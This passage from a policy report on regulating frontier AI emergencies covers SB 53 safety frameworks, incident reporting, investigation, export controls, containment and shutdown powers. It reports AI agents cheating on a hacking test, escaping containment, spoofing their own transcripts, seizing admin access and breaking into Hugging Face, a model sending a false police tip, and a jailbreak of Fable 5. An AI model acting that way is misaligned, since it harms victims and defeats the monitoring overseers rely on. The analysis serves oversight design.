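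Repetition shows that usable legal wording exists, that legislatures will pass it, and that large developers can tolerate it. This helps in the weeks after a disaster, when officials need text they can adopt. Congress already has some in the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026 that builds its section on frontier models around the same duties. But repetition doesn't show that the duties reduce harm, because none of the nine groups tested that.

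### The safety-framework duty, test by test

SB 53 is the clearest case to judge because it has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them since January 2026. This requirement does well on most of the tests.

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Pass | The law lists ten topics that a framework must address, including cybersecurity and the internal use of models |
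| Outside checking | Partial | Anyone can see whether a framework exists, but outsiders can seldom tell whether the company follows it |
| People to check | Partial | Checking for publication takes no specialists, but only the Attorney General can sue, and that office must judge technical disputes |
| Evidence | Weak | The evidence is indirect and mixed |
| Legal authority | Pass in California | The law gives way to any federal law that overrides it, and the June draft in Congress would suspend state laws on AI development for three years |
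| Compliance within months | Pass | The largest developers already had frameworks |
| Cheap, reversible mistakes | Pass | A company can revise its framework if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days |

The specification is weaker than the table suggests, because it covers the document but sets no required level of safety. The law requires a company to describe how it sets the thresholds at which a model's abilities become dangerous, but the company chooses those thresholds. It can be fined up to $1 million for each breach of its own framework, so precise, demanding promises expose it to more fines than vague ones. The company may also black out parts of the published text to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, though it must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

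A dispute about OpenAI showed the problem within weeks. According to Fortune (2026), the watchdog group the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. The model had reached the "high" level of cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework, which calls for safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and the group argued that OpenAI had not put those safeguards in place. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". In the safety report released with the model, OpenAI had written that it needed the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy (Fortune, 2026).

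OpenAI had therefore written the rule and then clarified it in its own favour in the release the rule was supposed to govern. Its reading may still be right. The duty to publish also had a benefit, because without it the group could not have made its complaint.

There is less evidence that frameworks prevent harm. OpenAI had one throughout the events that led to the Hugging Face break-in. One failure doesn't prove that frameworks are useless, and nobody can count the incidents they may have prevented. Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos was consistent with the Seoul commitments, though the company might have made the same choice without them. CSIS cites ratings by the non-profit SaferAI, which judged every company's risk management to be weak or very weak and gave the best of them 34 percent.

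The duty to publish a safety framework and follow it is ready now, and a government without one could copy the text of SB 53 within weeks. A stricter duty, in which a regulator sets the thresholds and a company must halt when a model crosses them, is only partly ready. In the 2024 survey, 97 percent of respondents considered such thresholds technically feasible, but Uuk and colleagues listed them among the subjects that still needed research. Before the stricter duty is ready, a regulator could tighten the existing one by requiring a company to resolve any ambiguity in its framework, in writing, before it releases a model that the ambiguous wording might cover.

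## Incident reporting and investigation

An incident-reporting duty requires a company to tell a public authority when something goes seriously wrong with one of its AI systems. It burdens a company much less than an audit or a delayed release would, and specialists in the 2024 survey thought it was the measure most likely to work. California has had such a duty since January 2026, but it probably did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face. A government legislating in a hurry after a disaster might well copy California's wording.

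### What a reporting rule has to settle

The most important choice is what triggers a report. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 share one definition of a "critical safety incident", with four categories:

1. Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk becomes real, with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage.
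3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to produce that behaviour, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

All three laws put the reporting duty on the developer, which usually knows most about its own models. SB 53 also requires the state to run a channel for the public to report incidents. But outsiders often can't tell whose model was involved; Hugging Face, for example, couldn't in July.

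Incident reporting deadlines vary. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) lists deadlines of 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. The EU AI Act sets no specific deadline, but its Code of Practice does for companies that sign it.

| Rule | First report due | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour notices, a suitable authority such as the police |
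| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | The state's new AI oversight office |
| EU AI Act | "Without undue delay"; for signatories of the Code, 2 to 15 days depending on the harm | The European Commission's AI Office |

The effect of a reporting deadline also depends on whether it runs from the event or from its discovery. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police in July, and that Anthropic detected it in late September and notified the police in early October. That was perhaps a week or two after discovery, which might have met California's deadline had the law covered the event, but more than two months after the tip was sent. A short deadline that runs from discovery therefore does little about a company that is slow to notice an incident.

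Under SB 53, a developer's incident report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of a model, and a "short and plain" description. The state may pass reports to the governor, the legislature, the federal government and appropriate state agencies, but not to other developers whose systems might fail in the same way. The public gets one aggregated summary a year.

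### Did OpenAI have to report the July break-in?

About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Arnold and Llerena (2026), writing for the AI law think tank LawAI in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, applied the shared definition to the incident. They concluded that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report. In practice, the question concerned only SB 53, because the New York and Illinois duties do not begin until January 2027.

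Three of the four categories do not apply, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. The fourth, deception, applies only if an incident meets all of its conditions.

The first condition is that the model used deceptive techniques against its developer to defeat controls or monitoring. The agents bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and went after stolen answers to the test, which looks like deception. But deception ordinarily implies intent, which is hard to establish for a program, and Arnold and Llerena point out that the agents may simply have used every means available to solve the task. When they wrote, nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* has since reported that some agents successfully spoofed their own transcripts, the records developers read to see what an agent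 has done. With that evidence, the incident probably meets this condition.

The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI's agents were taking a test, but ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking skill inside a closed environment, not to see whether the agents would deceive OpenAI or attack a real company. OpenAI could argue that a hacking test with the safeguards switched off invites attempts to break out. But that reading would exempt almost any accident during a cyber evaluation, so the incident arguably meets this condition too.

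The last condition is that the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", and the case for a duty to report probably fails here. The financial loss was limited, and Arnold and Llerena consider the event a long way from mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. If more capable hacking agents were enough to meet the condition, nearly every new model would count as an incident, because most improvements in AI make models more dangerous in that sense. The statutory definition of catastrophic risk does expressly include cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and escape from the developer's control. The July incident involved both, but not on the scale the definition requires, so a developer that kept quiet would have had a respectable legal argument.

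SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and LawAI notes that it is unclear from public data whether the research model that did most of the damage exceeded that threshold.

The deeper fault is that the reporting duty is circular. A company has to know whether an event reveals a greater risk of catastrophe before it knows whether to report, but the report is supposed to help the government find that out. LawAI says a developer cannot make this judgment with confidence. Even if OpenAI had decided that the duty applied, the law would have required it to disclose far less than it published voluntarily.

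### Why OpenAI told the European regulator

OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, but the AI Act may not have required it to. Article 55 requires providers of the most advanced models to report "serious incidents", but legislators wrote the definition for AI systems with a particular use and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment. LawAI finds that only harm to property could plausibly apply here, but "property" seems to mean physical objects, so on a literal reading the break-in was not a serious incident.

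The Commission has tried to close this gap with guidelines under which serious cybersecurity breaches also count. The Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed, also requires a report when a model's involvement directly or indirectly led to such a breach. Neither document binds a court, but both matter because the Commission is the only enforcer and has explained in them how it intends to enforce the rules.

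A second difficulty is that the Act applies to models on the EU market, and OpenAI never meant to release the research model. The other model in the test, GPT-5.6 Sol, was released publicly on July 9, two days before the agents began gaining access to Hugging Face's production systems. LawAI argues that Sol brought the incident under the Act, and that a complete report would have had to cover the research model too. If OpenAI had been testing only the research model, it might not have had to report the incident to the AI Office.

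Other cases suggest that companies do not reliably apply the broad reading of the Act. In May 2026 OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, a package registry for the Ruby programming language, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office. It has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal.

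### Triggers that do not wait for harm

Arnold and Llerena propose that companies report the information most likely to change what the government or the public believes about AI risks: unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Unexpected behaviour is worth looking for, but a duty to report it would be hard to enforce, because a developer that had watched its agents cheat for months could truthfully say that it expected the cheating.

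LawAI's later recommendations for amending SB 53 deal with this by listing events that an outsider could recognize. A developer would have to report unauthorized access to unreleased weights, a model bypassing its developer's controls, an autonomous cyberattack by a model, or disruption of critical infrastructure, whether or not harm followed. It would also have to report near misses and anything it considers material to public safety or national security. The duty would apply to the company and cover all its foundation models (large general models that it adapts to many uses), including internal ones and those still in training. State officials could add categories by regulation. The proposal has a route into law because California executive order N-9-26 directs state agencies to recommend a new definition that covers incidents like the July one.

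According to OpenAI's chronology, responders found on July 5 that agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system, which would count under the new trigger as getting round the developer's controls. New York's 72-hour deadline would have required a report by July 8, three days before the agents began breaking into Hugging Face's production systems. California's 15-day deadline would have required one by July 20, a week after the break-in ended. Staff had also seen agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, and a report on that would have been due by mid-June under either deadline. Whether these reports would have helped depends on an official reading them and having some power to act, and California's Office of Emergency Services has very little such power.

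Incident reports are hard to make both fast and detailed, because the engineers who could write a full account are also the ones trying to stop the damage. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice at first and a thorough report once the event is over or when officials ask for it. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports. This seems to me a good way to draft the rule, but readers of such a law should check whether the second report is compulsory, since it is optional in SB 53.

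Victims need separate notice. SB 53 requires developers to report to the state, but not to warn the company or person their model has harmed. In October, the federal agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published voluntary guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). Its reporting steps begin with coordinating with affected parties, then move to notifying the government and informing the public. Parnes (2026) complained in the TechRadar article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the guidance still leaves victims dangerously exposed. A duty to tell victims would at least require little of developers, and it would matter most in cases like the Philadelphia tip.

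The same federal document defines a "control incident", which could serve as a trigger for mandatory reporting. A control incident happens when an agent, without being told to, does something significant that breaches the operator's limits on its task or weakens human oversight. Hoefer notes that the definition applies even if nobody outside the company is affected and excludes cases where an attacker tricked the agent. The document also has a separate category for near misses.

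### Flooding, secrecy and the motive not to look

A broad trigger could produce more reports than a small office can handle. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks, and if every attempt counted as getting round a control, the reports would be useless. The usual solution is to require a short form or a quarterly summary for common events and a full report for rare ones. Arnold and Llerena add that regulators should be able to stop asking for a type of event once they understand it. I find this persuasive as long as someone has the authority to adjust the categories. A statute that fixed them would require too many reports or too few within a year.

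Companies worry more about who will get hold of a candid report. According to Hoefer, such a report may set out exactly what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew, which is what a plaintiff or prosecutor most wants. Europe's Code of Practice partly addresses this by not treating a report as an admission of wrongdoing. LawAI raises a stronger option, a safe harbour like the one in aviation, which protects people who report from sanctions. That would encourage candour, but it could also let a careless company avoid penalties by reporting, so a sensible version would protect the act of reporting and leave the underlying conduct open to penalties.

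Trade secrets also need protection, but confidentiality rules can be too strict. According to a California Assembly analysis of a late version of SB 53, amendments removed risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure and made the summaries sent to the state confidential. Arnold and Llerena object that some state laws also restrict officials from sharing such information, which leaves it with the agency least able to use it.

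The hardest objection to mandatory reporting is that a company that doesn't look for incidents has none to report. Anthropic found its October cases itself, reported them, and was publicly criticized for it. LawAI would add a duty to maintain reasonable detection procedures, and Arnold and Llerena want minimum requirements for risk assessments, so that a company can't reduce its obligations by assessing less. Both would help, though a regulator would have to decide what counts as "reasonable" detection. Monitoring internal tests as closely as other work would be a start.

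### The federal statement of October 9

On October 9 the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force Trump formed after the September accord, announced that incident reporting was now compulsory. It was responding to Anthropic's disclosure that a test model had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. News reports called the announcement a directive or a mandate, but the full text, published in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), is a press statement. It says that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and remedy any harm, and that the process "is not optional".

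The statement cites no statute, regulation or executive order as its authority. The only agreement it mentions is the non-binding memorandum Trump signed with the companies. It does not define an incident or say which office should receive reports. It warns that the government will not tolerate late notice, but Curi and colleagues noted that it did not explain penalties or enforcement. Under this report's definition, the statement was therefore a demand rather than a mandate. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described it as a rare effort by the administration to exert more power over AI companies.

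The measures that followed were mostly voluntary. The task force held its first formal meeting on October 15 and put Emil Michael, a Pentagon under secretary, in charge of building a reporting system. It did not discuss new laws or rules, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The federal practices came out on October 16.

For a few weeks the administration seemed to be relying on fear of lawsuits and regulators (Eastland, 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, mid-October). But on November 12 task force officials urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months, because the old standards might discourage companies from sharing information (Eastland, 2026, *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*). On December 3 the Department of Justice (2026) announced guidance for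 prosecutors judging companies' compliance programmes. It tells prosecutors to ask whether a company's records allow a reliable account of what its AI did and what instructions people gave it, but it creates no new obligations (Robinson, 2026, *DOJ tells prosecutors to ask whether companies can reconstruct what their AI did*). A company's lawyer could reasonably conclude that reporting was wise but that failing to report broke no particular rule.

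Congress could supply the missing authority. Representative Nathaniel Moran has drafted a bill that would require developers to tell the Commerce Department within seven days about safety incidents, security breaches and dangerous abilities they find in a model. The department would then have 48 hours to pass the most serious cases on to Congress. Collab365 Spaces' *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures* describes the bill as a draft with no penalties yet. The bill's best feature is that developers would have to report a dangerous capability even if nothing had gone wrong. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would also impose a reporting duty on every developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace: the FRONTIER Act*. The same threshold may have exempted the July research model.

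SB 53 (text at CounselStack) lets California designate a federal reporting rule that developers can follow instead of the state's, so a federal law would not necessarily make them report twice. The federal rule must be substantially equivalent or stricter, but it does not have to require a report to the state.

### Who would investigate

Officials learn from a report that something happened, but the state laws barely provide for finding out why. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the laws do not specify what investigation follows a report or what evidence a company must keep.

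The usual model for an AI incident investigator is the US National Transportation Safety Board. It is independent of the Federal Aviation Administration, which writes the rules for airlines. It can compel evidence, publishes its findings, and recommends changes, but it cannot fine anyone. Federal law keeps its reports out of damages suits, which gives companies less reason to withhold information. No AI body has all these features.

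- The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of access, since the Commission can demand information and get into the models themselves. But it also imposes the fines, so companies will talk to it through lawyers.
- CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing body, has the technical staff. Its work with developers is largely voluntary, and it would sometimes be judging failures of practices it had helped write.
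- California's Office of Emergency Services receives the reports but has no power under SB 53 to order a technical investigation.
- METR and Redwood Research examined the July incident because OpenAI invited them. An investigator who needs an invitation cannot insist on seeing what the company would prefer to hide.

The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government set up in 2022 to study major hacks, harshly criticized Microsoft's security in a 2024 report. The board had no subpoena power and was not established by statute, and the Department of Homeland Security dismissed all its members in January 2025. An AI board created only by executive order could be dismissed the same way.

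A useful board would need the agents' transcripts, the system logs, the task's prompts and incentives, the design of the test environment, and a record of every monitoring alert and how staff responded to it. It would also need to interview those staff and have the exact model, so that investigators could rerun it under the same conditions. Agents behave differently from one run to the next, so this would take many repetitions and a good deal of computing power. LawAI's amendments would cover much of what the board would need, with powers to compel records and testimony, examine systems with outside experts, and publish findings.

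Investigating an incident depends on the evidence still existing. Some customers of AI companies buy "zero data retention", which means the provider stores none of their prompts or outputs. Under Justice Department guidance, prosecutors should consider whether a company can justify this arrangement. LawAI wants developers to keep evidence of an incident for five years. Standards for collecting evidence are unfinished. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a May meeting of more than 400 people, lists evidence collection, information sharing and the division of responsibility among developers, deployers and users as work still to do.

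### Reporting is ready, and investigation partly so

| Test | Reporting duty | Investigation powers |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification | Pass: statutes, an EU reporting template and a federal definition of a control incident exist | Partial: draft powers exist, but evidence standards do not |
| Outside checking | Partial: victims expose some incidents, but purely internal ones can stay hidden | Pass, if investigators can compel evidence |
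| People to check | Partial: receiving reports takes few people, understanding them takes specialists | Weak: few experts, and many work for the developers |
| Evidence | Indirect: long use in aviation and strong expert support | Indirect: long use in aviation |
| Legal authority | Pass in California and the EU; federal law lacks it | Pass in the EU; weak in the United States |
| Compliance within months | Pass: OpenAI and Anthropic already report some incidents | Partial: keeping logs is quick, hosting investigators less so |
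| Cheap, reversible mistakes | Pass, apart from leaked secrets | Mostly pass |

Legislators could make incident reporting mandatory now. The weak part of the existing laws is the list of triggers, which a legislature could quickly replace with observable events while keeping SB 53's system for receiving reports. Outside checking would remain a weakness, and I don't expect any reporting law to catch a company determined to conceal an internal incident. But a law with observable triggers would cover the more common case of a company unsure whether it has to report.

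Mandatory investigation is either partly ready now or could be ready within about a year. Investigators need powers granted by statute, and the investigating body has to hire staff in a market where AI companies pay far more. The first emergency bill should require companies to preserve evidence before those powers and staff are in place, because an investigator appointed six months after a disaster can only work with the logs that companies kept in the first week.

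## Access controls, containment and shutdown powers

Logs help investigators explain a disaster afterwards. In the first hours, though, a government will want to stop the model involved, or keep it away from people who could do more damage with it. Public debate often treats the tools for this as one thing, but there are five, and they work in different ways:

- Limited release: a developer gives a model, or its most dangerous abilities, only to users it has vetted.
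- Identity checks: a developer or cloud company finds out who its customers are.
- Export controls: a government requires a licence before foreigners can use a model or rent the chips that run it.
- Security for weights and test environments: a developer keeps thieves from taking a model, and keeps a model under test from getting out.
- Shutdown orders: an official makes a developer slow, restrict or switch off a model.

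In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on two models within hours. The controls affected far more people than the government had targeted, because the developer lacked the identity checks needed to apply them more narrowly.

### The June 2026 order

On June 9 Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Claude Fable 5, released to the general public, had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's defensive cybersecurity programme. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

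Researchers at Amazon then found a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, and their report reached the government. At 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaking it. The company had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

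Anthropic could not reliably verify anyone's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He lifted the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1.

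In between, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99 percent of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also tested whether eight other models could produce the exploit that had alarmed officials. All eight could, including an older, smaller Claude model and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the order did not cover. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but outsiders could repeat the test. If the result is right, the order removed an ability that attackers could easily find elsewhere.

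Officials had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting a scale. It would score a jailbreak on how much more it lets a user do than existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attack still needs, and how easily others could find the technique. A government could use the finished scale to decide when to step in, though companies that sell the models would have written it.

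### What the order rested on

The order was an "is informed" letter, by which the Commerce Department privately tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. The department sends these fairly often to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) called the breadth of this one unprecedented. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions that Lutnick cited:

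1. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, in section 4817(b)(1), lets the department put interim controls on new technologies that national security depends on.
2. The department's own export regulations, in section 744.22(b), let it require a licence where an item might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

Both are open to challenge. A person who uses a model over the internet receives its answers, not the model itself. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department treated remote access to software as outside export law. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress, would extend the law to such access, which suggests that its supporters think the law does not yet cover it. The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, while the order applied to every foreigner.

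An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. Two Democrats and two Republicans asked in a June 18 letter whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the 2018 Act sets out for emerging technologies (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026). He also said companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of models.

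These doubts made no difference in the short run, because a company with 90 minutes to comply and a threat of prosecution has no time to ask a judge. The government could use its legal authority that evening, but there was no technical way to apply the order as written, so a measure aimed at foreigners also took the models away from Americans. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order.

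Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but it objected to how that power was used in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It argued that the power should come from a statute with a transparent process and technical grounds. It also argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, developers would have to stop releasing new models, because nobody can yet make one that resists all jailbreaks.

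### Checking who the customers are

Nationality is harder to establish than identity. A developer can ask a new customer for a passport or company registration, as banks do. But many people use a model through an employer's account, or through a product that another firm has built on it, and never deal with the developer. Their nationalities would need checking too, as would those of new employees when firms hire. After the June order, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed such controls (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

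A more modest rule would require companies to know which person or organization holds each account with access to the riskiest models. Inspectors could check compliance by trying to open accounts with false details, sampling customer files, and asking for a full list of account holders within a day. The list matters most in an emergency, because without it a government would have to either leave a model on or turn it off for everyone.

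Identity checks do little against a criminal using a stolen account, so developers also have to monitor what accounts do. Anthropic's own policy for Fable 5 is to keep customers' data for 30 days so that it can study and block jailbreaks, and it admits that this has hurt it with customers. A law requiring such retention would rule out the zero-retention contracts some businesses buy.

### Vetted users and the needs of defenders

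Anthropic had already limited the release of a Mythos model in April because of its hacking ability. In June, it gave the public the model behind classifiers that deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless, with a wider "safety margin" than in any earlier launch. When the classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, a weaker model answers it. Glasswing partners could put the same request to Mythos 5.

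On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials, calling this a "short-term step". The general release followed on July 9. No statute required this limited release, but OpenAI had good reason to agree because the government had just shut off a competitor's model.

Limits on commercial models can also hurt the people they are meant to protect, as Hugging Face found in July when safety filters blocked its defenders. To address this, Covino and colleagues recommend "differential access", which would give defenders fuller or earlier use of a powerful model than the general public. They want a federal strategy to cover government agencies, their contractors and operators of critical infrastructure.

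Mythos shows that a developer can limit access to an approved list, at least for large and well-known partners. On June 26 the government approved it for US organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure. But an approved list helps only organizations already on it when an attack begins, and small software firms and local hospitals rarely will be. A mandate could require developers to give same-day access to any organization that has reported an intrusion to the authorities. Attackers would then pose as victims, so someone would have to be on duty to verify requests.

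Whoever draws up the list also gains considerable power over the market. In a letter of August 3 (U.S. Senate, 2026), Gillibrand and four colleagues warned that customers who could not predict their access to American models would turn to Chinese ones. They noted that one Chinese lab's share price roughly doubled after the June suspension. A single share price is weak evidence, but Hugging Face did turn to a Chinese model when the American ones refused.

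A regulator could check compliance with a limited-release duty by asking the developer for its access criteria and list of approved users, then trying to reach the restricted model from an account that isn't on the list. Deciding which models the duty should cover would be harder, because that depends on tests of what each model can do.

### Export controls on remote chips

Controls on chips have a firmer basis than controls on models. For years, Chinese companies have been able to rent computing power in third countries, using chips they could not import. On November 15, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS 2026) announced a rule to close this gap.

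Under the rule, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies from China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of chip power, which is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips. Data centres that work together as one network count together, so an operator can't stay under the threshold by splitting a customer's computing across linked sites.

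The test is where a customer or its ultimate parent company has its headquarters. Inspectors can check that against company registers, contracts and shipping records, which is much easier than checking the nationality of millions of users. Front companies remain a weakness, as does the condition that the supplier must know about the end use.

BIS used a fast procedure, filing the rule on November 16 and putting it into effect on November 19, with public comments open until January 19, 2027. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days, until February 17, to obtain a licence. Drafting took far longer, as the administration had promised a replacement for the previous government's chip rule in May 2025. A department starting from nothing after a disaster could not count on finishing a rule in a few weeks.

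The November rule also deleted the export category for model weights, which the government had not been enforcing. That leaves private letters, like the one in June, as the way to control model exports. Mayer Brown suggests that once officials know which technical features worry them, they could publish a temporary control under the export-law category for new technologies. Every developer with a comparable model would then face the same rule.

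Chip controls would be of little use in the first days after an incident, because they can slow a foreign developer's next model but do nothing about one that is already running elsewhere.

### Securing weights and test environments

Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without any of the controls described so far. SB 53 already requires large developers to cover cybersecurity in their safety frameworks, and a bill that ArcaMax described in June would require them to explain how they protect unreleased weights, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. Both measures cover documentation and set no minimum level of security. A standard that required protection against a foreign intelligence service would be expensive and slow to meet.

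Containment protects everyone else from a model under test. Judging by the July break-in, a basic duty would require developers to keep test systems apart from the open internet and from their other systems, and to give agents only the credentials a task needs. Developers would record what agents do in logs that the agents cannot alter, since some of OpenAI's agents falsified their own transcripts. An alarm would sound whenever an agent reached outside the test environment. A named person would have the authority and the duty to stop the run, because OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after the June alert.

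A containment duty cannot guarantee that a capable model stays contained. According to Covino and colleagues, OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown software flaw. Inspectors should therefore test a company's ability to detect escapes as well as its barriers. They could have a harmless program try to leave the test environment, without warning the staff, and time how long the company takes to notice and stop it. Covino and colleagues also list questions for Congress that inspectors could use, such as how often in the past year an internal agent acted outside its authorized limits, and whom the company told.

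China already has official wording for monitoring duties. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe emergency guidelines from September 2025 that recommend automated, real-time monitoring of the inputs and outputs of generative AI services. The guidelines are aimed at services, so a duty on internal testing would need its own text. Zhang and colleagues also find that China's rules so far deal mainly with harmful content and ordinary security problems and much less with catastrophes.

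Companies could put basic controls in place quickly, as Anthropic's suspension of live internet access in October suggests. But cutting off access makes testing less realistic, because some abilities only show up when an agent can use the internet.

### What a shutdown can reach

How much a shutdown order achieves depends on where the model is running. In the simplest case, the developer runs it on computers it controls, users send requests over the internet, and the company can stop the model by no longer answering them. Anthropic did this with Fable 5 within hours in June. It then had to restore the model on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as well as its own, so an order may have to cover several companies. A shutdown harms customers who have built the model into their work. A hospital that loses it without warning needs an older version or a competitor's model to fall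 back on.

An agent that is already acting on someone else's systems is harder to deal with. It normally consults the model before each step, so cutting off the model stops it from making new decisions but doesn't undo what it has already done. Passwords it has stolen can still be used, and programs it has planted on other machines keep running until somebody removes them. An agent set up to use several providers could switch to another company's model, and one that had copied its own weights to an outside computer would not need a provider.

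Officials also have to know whose model is responsible. In July, Hugging Face and OpenAI needed a week after the break-in ended to work this out. Covino and colleagues propose verifiable identifiers for agents that deal with critical infrastructure, which would shorten the search if the operator had followed the rules.

Nobody can recall model weights once people have downloaded them. Anyone who has the files can copy them, run the model on a private machine with no connection to the developer, and retrain it to remove its safeguards. A government can make websites delete their copies and forbid companies in its territory to use the model, but it can't find every copy and has no authority over those in other countries. Reddie (2026) likewise argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that export controls cannot practically contain a model after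 publication.

The same property helped Hugging Face in July, when it used a downloaded Chinese model that no company's filter could block and no official could have switched off. A government that wants control over an open-weight model has to act before the developer publishes it, and defenders would then lose those benefits.

### The Lieu–Moran bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced on July 23, would give the United States a shutdown power designed for AI. The draft is stamped July 13, eight days before OpenAI's announcement, so the sponsors had it largely ready before the public knew whose models had broken into Hugging Face.

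The Secretary of Homeland Security would hold the power, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the department's civilian cyber-defence agency, and after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The Secretary would first have to determine that one of four things had happened outside testing:

1. A model interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
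2. A model did something its developer or operator did not intend, and killed at least 10 people or caused at least $100 million in damage.
3. A model hid an ability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown system.
4. Its developer or operator lost control of it, for example because it changed its own safety restrictions or got hold of its own weights.

The order would have to be proportionate, and could range from suspending particular accounts to a full shutdown. The company would have to preserve the weights and activity records, warn users where feasible, and confirm that it had complied. CISA would verify compliance by audit or inspection. The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would be treated as denied, and the company could go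 to a federal appeals court.

The bill would impose fines of up to $2 million a day for breaking its standing duties, such as maintaining the ability to shut a model down, and up to $20 million a day, or $7.3 billion over a year, for disobeying an emergency order.

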